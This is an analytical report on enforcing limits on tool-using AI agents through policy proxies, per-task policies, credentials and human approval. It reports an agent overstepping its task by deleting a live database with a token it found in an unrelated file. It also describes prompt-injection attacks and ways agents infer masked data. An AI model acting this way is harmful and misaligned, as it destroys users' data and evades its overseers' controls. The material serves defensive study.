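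Trimming replies provided much of the protection. With only the controls that refuse calls, narrow queries and drop records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, masking fields and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in the remaining text raised it to 100%. As these controls were added, the share of requested jobs done fell from 75.1% to 66.2%, while safe and useful work rose from 21.8% to 63.0%.

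The test is good evidence that fixed rules can stop leaks that prompts don't, but much weaker evidence about how much those rules would interfere with ordinary work. Redpanda, which uses OBPE in production, chose tasks where the policy was relevant, and the five tasks the policy didn't affect are too few to estimate how often it would block harmless requests.

### What still leaked

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agent had worked out the exact address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Some of these answers included the address in an explanation of why the agent wouldn't disclose it.

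Another agent learned part of what a hidden field contained by counting matches. The proxy masked email addresses in the results but still let the agent filter by them. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one each. The proxy allowed every query and no reply contained an address, but the match counts revealed parts of the masked addresses.

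Attackers who adapted to the agent's answers did little better than chance discoveries like these. In 20 tasks, a model playing the attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with the proxy. The attacking model didn't know how the proxy worked, so an attacker who studied the filters might find more ways to count hidden values. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts or limiting repeated queries, but they tested neither.

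### A policy written for one task

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues built at Google, writes a new policy for each user request. Before the agent starts, a policy-writing model receives only the request and the tool documentation. It writes a policy specifying which sequences of tool calls are allowed. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy as the agent works.

The notation extends regular expressions, a standard way of describing patterns in sequences. A dot means "then", a plus sign between two steps means "either", and an asterisk means "any number of times". `@x` stores a call and its result under the name `x`, and `PREDICATE` names a short Python function that must accept an argument's value. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy could be:

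```python
list_transactions@tx . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
    amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def is_sender(recipient):
    return any(t["sender"] == recipient for t in last_week(tx.result))

def is_amount(amount):
    return any(t["amount"] == amount for t in last_week(tx.result))
```

`last_week` is a helper function that keeps only the payments received in the past seven days. Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of states joined by permitted steps. This automaton has a starting state, a state after the agent has read the transactions, and a final state after the payment. Suppose Dana sent the user $40 last week, nobody else sent anything, and a planted email contains instructions for the agent to pay Eve.

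| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| `send_money(recipient="eve", amount=500)` | Denied, because the agent has not read the transactions |
| `list_transactions()` | Allowed, and Sapien stores the result as `tx` |
| `send_money(recipient="eve", amount=40)` | Denied, because Eve sent nothing last week |
| `send_money(recipient="dana", amount=40)` | Allowed |
| `send_money(recipient="dana", amount=40)` | Denied, because no step remains |

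For the task "summarise my inbox", the policy would allow tools for reading email but not `send_money`, so any attempted payment would fail. The agent can still have `send_money` for tasks whose policies allow it.

The refund policy has a gap because each function checks one argument independently of the other. If Eve had sent $1 last week and Dana $40, a hijacked agent could refund $40 to Eve. A tool such as `refund_transaction(id)` would close the gap, because the payment system would take the recipient and the amount from the same record. Tiffany and colleagues note more generally that a policy can be only as tight as the tools allow. It is easy to constrain `send_money` but very hard to decide in advance what an arbitrary Python program may do, so they withheld a general Python tool from every agent in one of their two benchmarks.

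Sometimes a call could belong to more than one part of the policy. If the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, the agent searches the inbox twice, and either search could be for either task. Sapien keeps both interpretations open until a later call fits only one.

Some requests don't contain enough information for a full policy. If the user writes "do the tasks on my TODO list", the tools the agent needs depend on what the list says. Sapien's policy then permits only opening the list and leaves a placeholder, written `defer`, for the rest. After the agent fetches the list, the policy-writing model reads it and fills in the placeholder. This is tighter than permitting every tool from the start, but anyone who can edit the list can also influence the policy.

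Other conditions depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The policy can use a model to answer a yes-or-no question about each of these, giving it only the texts it needs to compare. If planted text causes the model to answer wrongly, the limits on tools, recipients and the order of steps still apply.

### How much a hijacked agent could still do

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 mostly short tasks in areas such as banking and travel, agents completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than without it. On the 108 longer tasks of Toolathlon, which has more than 600 tools, the success rate with Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On a 20-task subset with all four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of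 80 without it.

The security evaluation checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve an attacker's goal, rather than counting how many planted attacks worked. It assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every model that read untrusted text during the task. One baseline, an unrestricted agent, stops 0% of attacks on this measure. The other was an allowlist that a model wrote for each task, which named the permitted tools but did not limit their arguments or order.

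| Test | Attack cases | Ruled out by allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon subset, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Allowlists do well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. For Toolathlon, the researchers wrote attacks that misuse the task's own tools, such as changing a rejected job candidate to a strong hire in a summary of interview feedback. An allowlist has to permit the tool that writes the summary. Sapien stopped about twice as many of these attacks as allowlists did.

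On Toolathlon, the finer policy reduced task completion no more than the allowlist did. A model that must permit a tool for the whole task or not at all often withholds it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a list of jobs from an email. The allowlist left out `send_email` because that tool could leak data, and the task failed because the email required a reply. Sapien waited until the agent had read the email and then permitted a reply to the sender.

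On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien missed depended on meaning, usually the meaning of text that the agent wrote. On AgentDojo, most of the rest used tools for reading, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore. On Toolathlon, 16% of the misses came from policies that were looser than necessary, such as those that fixed the folder the agent could write to but not the file.

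Sapien's false blocks often occurred because the policy-writing model guessed wrong about data it had not seen. One policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, blocks were rare, but only 17 of the 54 denied calls led to an allowed one, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a denial failed. Many of these denials blocked the one change the task required, so the agent had no other way to complete it.

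Sapien also slows agents down. Toolathlon tasks averaged 679 seconds with it and 548 without. On AgentDojo, writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds, longer than many unrestricted agents needed for the whole task. A company would hardly accept that delay for a simple refund, though Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar requests.

### Progent and ActGov

The idea of a model that writes rules for each task is older than Sapien. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a list of permitted calls from the user's request, and their system blocks every call that no rule permits. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the old policy `P` with the new policy `P'`. If `A(P)` is the set of calls that `P` allows, the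 update is a narrowing when:

```text
A(P') ⊆ A(P)
```

The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Otherwise, the update takes effect automatically. Suppose the agent is posting a summary of emails to the user's Slack account and learns that the account name is "alice". An update that limits messages to that account is a narrowing, so it takes effect automatically. If a planted email then causes the policy-writing model to add `send_email` to the policy, the solver identifies an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

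Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while agents completed about as many tasks as before. The approval step did not contribute to that result, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion of the policy. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that a model derived from the request before the agent read anything else. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review was far less work than approving each call.

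Each of Progent's rules applies to a single call, so it can't require in advance that a payment match a transaction the agent will read later. A model has to add the recipient and amount to the rule after the agent reads them, and the tool results that model reads may contain planted text. Sapien can write the condition before the agent starts. It has to read outside text again only when the user has delegated part of the task to that text.

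*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check the rules before the agent is deployed. A model first drafts the rules from tool descriptions, examples of harmless tasks and records of successful attacks. The solver then searches for a situation in which the rules would permit something that a stated security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once no such situation remains, administrators review the rules and freeze them.

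At runtime, ActGov works out which tools the user's task needs, describes each proposed call with a fixed set of labels, and applies the frozen rules to those labels. One label records whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text. A model assigns some of the labels, so the solver's guarantee covers the rules but not labeling mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with Progent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks often require the agent to find out from outside content what it should act on. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-pro:

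| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov, rules from the same benchmark | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, rules from the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Progent worked well on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it prevented agents from finishing most of the tasks they could otherwise complete. ActGov let agents finish many more of the AgentDyn tasks, but unlike Progent, it was tested on half of the benchmark's attack cases after its rules had been developed on the other half, over ten rounds of revision with human review. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules to the other benchmark, ActGov still stopped every attack, but agents could not do most of the tasks. A company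 that adopted ActGov would need examples of its own work to develop the rules, and new examples whenever that work changed.

The table also shows why a low attack success rate is not enough. An earlier defence, CaMeL, let no attacks succeed on AgentDyn in the same tests, but its agents completed no tasks.

### Why the percentages do not compare

OBPE's failure rate of 0.2% and the 5 to 7% of attacks that Sapien's policies left open on AgentDojo measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that fixed rules are safer. Millstone and colleagues counted what went wrong when agents ran, and many of those agents were simply trying to do their jobs. Tiffany and colleagues assumed a completely hijacked agent and counted every attack the policy would permit as a success, even if all current models would resist it.

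The studies also define harm differently. OBPE counts it as a failure if protected data reaches the model, while Sapien mainly limits what the agent does with the data and often leaves reading tools open. Redpanda's tests used policies that people had prepared for those systems, but Sapien had to generate its policies from unfamiliar requests. The task completion figures aren't directly comparable either, because OBPE's include tasks that the policy was meant to stop, while Sapien's come from harmless tasks that an ideal policy would allow.

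A company can combine the two approaches. The shop could set a fixed ceiling of $100 on unapproved refunds and remove delivery notes from the logs, then use a policy for each task to decide whether the agent may issue a refund at all. Progent supports fixed prohibitions that a task's policy can't lift. Neither of the two main studies tested such a combination, so it's unknown how much useful work it would prevent the agent from finishing.

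### A model that writes rules for a model

Trusting a model to write the rules may seem circular if companies can't trust one to choose its own actions. The model has to infer the permitted operations, recipients and time limits from a goal such as "triage these tickets" (an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026), and it can infer them wrongly.

Tiffany and colleagues reply that writing a policy is safer than carrying out the task. The policy-writing model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so a planted email can't reach it unless the user has delegated part of the task to outside text. It also only has to translate a request into rules, without working through dozens of steps in which it could drift from the goal or take unplanned steps. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a similar separation. Its policy-writing model runs before the agent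 receives outside content, and must cite evidence in the user's request for every permission that would let the agent change something.

The first reason is a good answer to prompt injection, but it doesn't help if the model misunderstands the user. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, the same model wrote the policy and acted as the agent, so it could make the same mistake in both roles. If it takes "clean up the old volumes" to include the live one, the policy will permit the agent to delete the live volume. Tiffany and colleagues also assume that the policy-writing model is properly trained and uncompromised. A model with hidden aims could write a loose policy and later exploit it.

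Vague requests make this worse. *OverAct* (2026) tested seven models on three versions of each request, from precise to vague, that all required the same minimum set of tools. Agents kept almost entirely to that set when the request was precise but used many unnecessary tools when it was vague. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien also writes a wide policy when the request is vague. The policy is therefore likely to be loosest when the agent is most likely to use tools it does not need.

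Even so, the arrangement is better than asking a model to approve each call, because the policy is written before the agent reads anything hostile, and code applies it the same way each time. A person can also read the policy first. Sapien doesn't require this, but Progent can, and its best security result came from human review. Checking the policy might take longer than doing a routine task, but reading one short policy seems worthwhile for a long task with access to payments or live systems.

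### Harms that no rule here addresses

All these systems treat the user's request, or the owner's policy, as correct, so a mistaken request to delete a file still goes through. Ambiguous requests can also cause harm. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox has messages from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such ambiguity and ask the user before writing the policy.

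An attacker can also influence a choice that the rules leave open. Shi and colleagues give the example of planted text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones. The purchase is within the task and the tool call's arguments are valid, so Progent doesn't block it. Progent also doesn't check what the agent tells the user, so false information in an answer can do harm without any forbidden call.

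A policy on tool calls also cannot make an agent finish its work. If planted text persuades the agent to give up, there is no call to block. A hijacked agent might still leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

Finally, a clear and honest request can still be too dangerous to carry out without further review. Sapien can't tell from the request how much risk the company accepts, so for actions such as large transfers, Tiffany and colleagues would add a separate confirmation step after Sapien's check.

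## Does naming an autonomy level limit what an agent can do?

Redpanda's proxy and Sapien limit an agent because ordinary code refuses calls that their policies don't include. An autonomy level may have no such code and exist only as a line in a company document, a sentence in the system prompt or the name of a mode in a menu. Such labels describe what the agent is supposed to do. The enforced tier is the set of actions that will take effect if the agent requests them, which depends on credentials and checks.

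Claude Code has both kinds of rule. Programmers can write standing instructions in a file called `CLAUDE.md`, whose contents Anthropic describes as "context, not enforced configuration". They can also write permission rules, which Anthropic states are enforced by Claude Code, not the model. The model might still delete files despite a ban in `CLAUDE.md`, but Claude Code will block the deletion tool if a permission rule denies it.

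An agent often has several routes to the same effect, each with its own credential and checks. If `C` is the set of actions that a route's credential permits, and `K` is the set that its checks let through without a person, then the agent can do all of this on its own:

```text
(C1 ∩ K1) ∪ (C2 ∩ K2) ∪ (C3 ∩ K3) ∪ ...
```

An agent can take an action if even one route to it is open. A company can restrict the route it has in mind without changing what the agent can do, because the agent also has access to a forgotten token with broader permissions.

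### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS rented its servers from the hosting company Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

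1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the rehearsal copy of the product.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The token was valid, and Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation.
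5. The volume held the production data, and Railway deleted it immediately. The volume's backups disappeared too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had written rules against actions like this. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against guessing and another against destructive git commands that the user had not requested. (Git is a program for tracking changes to code.) The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Many headlines called this reply a confession. A model generates such an explanation after the fact, so it may not describe what produced the earlier call. The reply is better evidence that the rules were in the agent's context.

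Even a policy engine that enforced the second rule exactly as written would have allowed the call, because deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A deny-by-default policy would have refused it, since no rule permitted an agent working on staging to delete volumes.

Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and also gives an example involving a named mode, Cursor's Plan Mode. Cursor markets this mode as restricting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 that the mode's enforcement had a critical bug, after an agent deleted files and shut down running programs even though the user had told it not to run anything.

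### Where the accounts disagree

Crane published his account the day after the deletion, when he believed that three months of data were gone. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both reported the loss that way. At the time, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

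Railway later recovered the data, however, according to a 27 April post by Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

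PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API request and asked whether Railway could restore it from a backup (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

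Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but that this one had the broadest scope available and the process for creating it didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one environment of one project. These types limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Only OAuth, which Railway intends for outside applications acting on a user's behalf, grants permissions that the user approves individually.

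Crane was therefore wrong that all tokens reach everything, but right about the limit that mattered most. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, a token for managing them had to work in production, so even the narrowest token in Railway's dashboard would have covered the environment that held the live database. A token confined to staging would have been safer, but it couldn't have managed those domains.

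Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, so the account of the staging task and the agent's reasons relies on Crane. Railway independently confirms the token's scope, the request and the missing delay.

### What would have stopped the deletion

Several controls could have prevented the loss or reduced it, and none of them requires a better model.

| Where | Control | Effect on 24 April |
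|---|---|---|
| Harness | Hold shell commands that contact outside services | The request waits for a person, who might still approve it |
| Developer's machine | Keep tokens out of files the agent can read | The agent has no credential to send |
| Network | Let the agent contact only the services its task needs | The request never reaches Railway, unless the task needs Railway's API |
| Credential | Issue a token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the deletion |
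| Railway's API | Delay deletions by 48 hours | The database goes offline, but PocketOS can restore it |
| Backups | Keep a recent copy somewhere else | The deletion succeeds, but PocketOS loses much less data |

PocketOS could have applied the controls on its own machine and network without Railway's help. The best protection would have been a token that could only change domains, because that limit applies even when someone leaves the token in the wrong file. However, only Railway could have offered such a token.

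Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as they already were in the dashboard. Railway also began delaying the deletion of the backups. These changes protect customers from accidental deletions by scripts and tired employees as well as agents, and they don't require anyone to recognise a dangerous request before it runs. But someone has to notice the loss within two days, which is almost certain for a live database and much less certain for an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter.

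Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Unlike the delay, this would have kept the database online, but it would also have stopped every automated script that legitimately deletes volumes.

Some of the underlying conditions remain. In its Postgres database guide, Railway still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and advises customers to keep separate copies. It also tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Railway's access groups, which limit what each person can see, don't apply to these tokens because they don't represent a person.

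Railway also offers an MCP server for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong even for agents that use only the server. And if an old account token is still on the disk, adding the safer server doesn't reduce what the agent can do.

### Permissions that users widen themselves

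PocketOS didn't know how much its token allowed. Users also widen an agent's permissions deliberately, usually to avoid interruptions.

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs most shell commands, but a user can write an allow rule so that matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for the shell. That share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The first reading seems likelier and would mean that nearly all rule-writers had a broad rule, while the second would mean that just under half did.

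Other users turned off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Suppose a company's policy in June stated that its coding agents ask before they run commands. If its staff behaved like the average user, that statement was false from the start in one of every four sessions. In many of the others, it was true only of commands that no allow rule covered. Users didn't have to bypass a control, because the product let them change the setting.

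The figures do not show how much danger this caused. Some of the sessions without prompts may have run in a sealed container with no valuable credentials, where the container limited what the agent could do. The figures also predate the August switch to auto mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Turning the shop's tiers into permissions

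To enforce its four tiers, the online shop first needs a table that covers every environment in which the agent works.

| Tool call | Test copy | Staging | Live shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_logs` | Run alone | Run alone | Run alone |
| `issue_refund`, up to $100 | Run alone | Run alone | Run and notify |
| `issue_refund`, over $100 | Run alone | Run alone | Wait for approval |
| `restart_service` | Run alone | Run and notify | Wait for approval |
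| `delete_volume` | Wait for approval | Wait for approval | Never run |
| Shell command with an unclear effect | Never run | Never run | Never run |
| Any tool not in this table | Never run | Never run | Never run |

The column headings are labels too. The table is written for a staging environment where refunds go to a dummy payment system. If a developer has connected staging to the real one, the agent can refund $5,000 of real money without asking anyone. The shop has to enforce the separation with separate accounts and credentials before it can rely on the columns.

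The shop can keep the table in a repository where a second employee must approve every change, and load it into its policy engine as background data. The agent's credentials should not let it edit that repository or the policy engine's configuration. Otherwise, an agent that is denied an action while trying to finish a task could edit the table to allow that action.

The policy engine also needs the calling agent's identity and environment, and neither can come from the model. The platform that starts the agent should give it an identity, and the gateway should look up the environment from that identity and the actual target of the call.

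Next, the shop needs a separate credential for each tier. The credential for small refunds works only up to $100, and the payment system enforces that cap. The approval service holds the credential for large refunds and restarts, and uses it only after a person accepts the request. No credential in the agent's system can delete a live volume. A mistake in the gateway's rules then doesn't immediately move an action into a freer tier, because the credential used for the call still doesn't permit the action.

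The employee's authority can further limit the agent's. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway exchanges the employee's login token for a weaker one that names both the employee and the agent, and each tool permits only what both may do. If a trainee may refund up to $50 and the agent up to $100, the agent can refund only up to $50 when it works for the trainee. Without this step, the trainee could use the agent to exceed their own limit.

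New tools start in the last row of the table. By default, the shop's policy blocks any tool that no rule mentions, and someone has to assign the tool a tier before the agent can use it. A tool can also change after the shop has classified it, particularly if an outside company runs it. Podala Narasimha's gateway therefore stores a hash of each tool's description and argument format when a person approves the tool. If the hash later changes, the gateway blocks the tool until someone reviews it again.

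### Tools that can do almost anything

A table that assigns each tool to a tier works only if each tool has a predictable effect. A shell, a tool that sends arbitrary web requests and a tool that runs any database query can each have effects that belong in any tier. At PocketOS, the deletion was a web request sent with an ordinary command-line program. A table with one row for that program would have put the deletion in the same tier as fetching a web page.

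AI SDK's documentation describes this as a gap in the check. The toolkit requests a policy decision when the model calls a tool directly, so a rule about a particular action doesn't apply if the agent performs the same action through a general-purpose tool. The fix is to translate the general request into the specific action it would perform, then apply the rule for that action. If a shell command would restart the live checkout service, the policy should return the same decision as it does for `restart_service`.

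The translation often isn't possible, because the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. The documentation recommends refusing anything that the code cannot reduce to one clear action, which in practice means permitting only a short list of command forms. The toolkit's example application restricts its shell tool to a list of read-only commands.

Even a correct translation covers only what the request describes, and an approved program can have side effects that don't appear in its arguments. The documentation advises running such code in a sandbox and treating the sandbox, not the approval, as the boundary. The shop could give its agent a shell in a container that has a copy of the logs but no credentials or network connection. A command with an unclear effect could run there, since the worst it could do is damage the copy.

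The alternative is to remove the general-purpose tool from the agent. This is simplest for the shop, whose agent has four narrow tools and rarely needs anything else. But a coding agent could hardly build or test a program without a shell. Such agents need a sandbox with carefully chosen contents, because a table of tools gives little information about what they do.

### The same table on Kubernetes

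Podala Narasimha's October 2026 architecture is for agents that operate Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's programs across many machines. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and requires every limit to hold anyway.

It also sorts tools by environment. Unlike the shop's table, it has a separate tier for proposals, such as pull requests, which the agent can make on its own in every environment, including production. Podala Narasimha recommends that every tool that changes something also have a version that only proposes the change. This would be of little use to the shop for refunds, but it would be a good way to let the agent suggest new settings for the checkout service.

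Several barriers enforce the table. The agent runs under its own identity and has no network route to the Kubernetes API server, the program that accepts every change to the system. It can contact only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up network addresses. The gateway sends each call to OPA for a decision and holds any call that needs approval. Separate tool servers sit behind the gateway, each with its own narrow credentials that are never exposed to the agent. The proposal server, for example, can only open pull requests.

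When a tool server sends a change to the API server, the API server checks it again against its own admission rules. Podala Narasimha accepts the duplication because the gateway has more context about the request, while the API server's check applies however the request arrives. If a planted log line led the agent to try to shut down the checkout program, the gateway should refuse the call. If someone had misconfigured the gateway and it let the call through, the API server should refuse it.

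This is a much stronger arrangement than a level written in a prompt, but a table and its enforcement can easily diverge, as they do here. The table lets an agent restart a program in development without asking. The sample OPA policy permits restarts only in production, with approval, so it would refuse the development restart by default. The table also allows deletions in development and staging after approval, whereas the sample admission rule forbids agents to delete programs in any environment. These mismatches err toward safety because the rules are stricter than the table. Podala Narasimha presents the samples as illustrations, but a company that copied them would have a table that didn't match what its agents could do.

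Two gaps in the sample admission rule would matter more. The rule covers programs but not storage volumes, so the company would have to leave permission to delete volumes out of the agent's role. It also matches only the agents' identities, although the tool servers make the actual calls. Podala Narasimha's list of components corrects this by applying the rules to both. But a rule that matches on identity can't cover an administrator's token left in a file, because the API server would treat an agent using it as an administrator. PocketOS had this problem. The architecture deals with it by keeping such tokens where the agent can't read them and by blocking the agent's route to the API server.

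Podala Narasimha supports the design with worked attack scenarios rather than experiments. The scenarios show that the barriers fit together in theory, but each company has to test whether it has set them up correctly.

### A test that does not depend on the model

The shop can test the limit by ordering the agent to exceed its tier. It creates a disposable volume and applies the live shop's rules to it. The employee then tells the agent to delete the volume and says the deletion is authorised, so that the model is more likely to try.

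If the model declines, the test hasn't shown whether the limit works, because the same model might make the call later in the middle of a long task, as the agent at PocketOS did. The shop should therefore repeat the test without the model. An administrator writes a short script that sends the same tool call to the gateway under the agent's identity, then sends the equivalent request to the storage system with the agent's credential.

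| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The model declines and makes no call | Nothing about the enforced tier |
| The model makes the call and the gateway refuses it | The gateway blocked this call |
| The script makes the call and the gateway refuses it | The gateway's refusal does not depend on the model |
| The storage system refuses the agent's credential | The limit holds even if the gateway fails |
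| The volume disappears | The tier is only a label |

The administrator should check that the volume still exists and not rely on the reply alone. Railway's API, for example, can return HTTP status 200 for a denied request and include the denial in a list of errors. A script that checked only the status would record the denied request as a deletion. If deletion is delayed, the administrator could make the reverse mistake and conclude that the request was denied, because the data is still recoverable even though the agent had the power to delete it.

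The test also has to cover credentials that nobody meant the agent to have. The administrator can list every token that the agent's account can read and check what each one permits. At PocketOS, a test with only the intended staging credential might have passed, but an inventory of the developer's files would have included the domain token. The administrator would then have had to check that token's permissions, because nobody could have inferred them from its purpose.

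The shop can run the scripted part automatically whenever someone changes a tool, a credential or a rule. Switching to a new model should not change the results. If it does, part of the limit depended on the old model behaving well.

### What labels are still good for

Defenders of autonomy levels can fairly reply that a level is meant to record what an organisation has agreed to and who agreed to it, not to enforce it. Zheng and colleagues' allowed levels work this way at ExxonMobil, where reviewers decide how much autonomy the organisation will be accountable for. Engineers can't build a check until someone has decided what it should refuse. A level with a named owner also gives that person a reason to ask which credentials the agent holds. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway pointed to the token's scope and the confusing process for choosing it.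 No one had clearly been responsible for ensuring that an agent working on staging could reach only staging.

The other reply is that good models usually follow instructions. Anthropic says that Claude follows instructions more consistently when they are specific and concise, so a rule that mentioned Railway volumes might have worked better than one about git. In Trajectory Labs' tests, recent Claude models resisted almost all planted instructions, even with permission prompts bypassed. Those tests measured resistance to attacks, though, and the agent at PocketOS was trying to finish its task, with no attacker involved.

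The risk of a violation also depends on how many chances the model has to break a rule. Suppose a model follows a rule against deleting data in 99.9% of the situations in which it would otherwise delete something. If a company's agents meet 1,000 independent situations like this a year, the chance of at least one forbidden deletion is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Better training can lower that figure, but the company can't know how often the model will break the rule in its own work until something goes wrong.

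An instruction is therefore enough when the company could tolerate the agent ignoring it. The shop can ask its agent to restart test copies outside working hours, because a restart at noon would delay a developer by one minute, but it can't rely on an instruction to protect the orders volume.

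## Do human reviewers catch dangerous actions?

In the online shop's table, a refund over $100 waits for approval. The gateway can hold the request back from the payment system until a manager answers, but it can't ensure that the manager reads what is on the screen. If the manager approves every request, the approval tier only delays bad refunds.

Two habits could produce this result. One is approval fatigue, the tendency to accept requests automatically after seeing too many. The other is automation bias, the overreliance on machines mentioned in the EU's AI Act. The worry is older than language models. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, credit Lisanne Bainbridge with observing in 1983 that when a machine takes over a job, its former operators may have to watch over it instead, which is the most difficult task of all. Bainbridge added that the less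 often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

The most direct evidence about agents comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also had auto mode, its automated reviewer, judge the same commands.

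The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

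Testers refused six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. If a company added a person to check every call that auto mode allows, and that person performed as the testers did, the number of dangerous commands stopped would rise from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. They probably refused fewer because the commands that the model missed also looked harmless to people.

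A company could instead let a person overrule auto mode's blocks. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked, so if that person answered as the testers did, only 137 would stay blocked. A user who knows that auto mode has just blocked a command might be more careful than a tester who saw an ordinary prompt, but could still override a correct block.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

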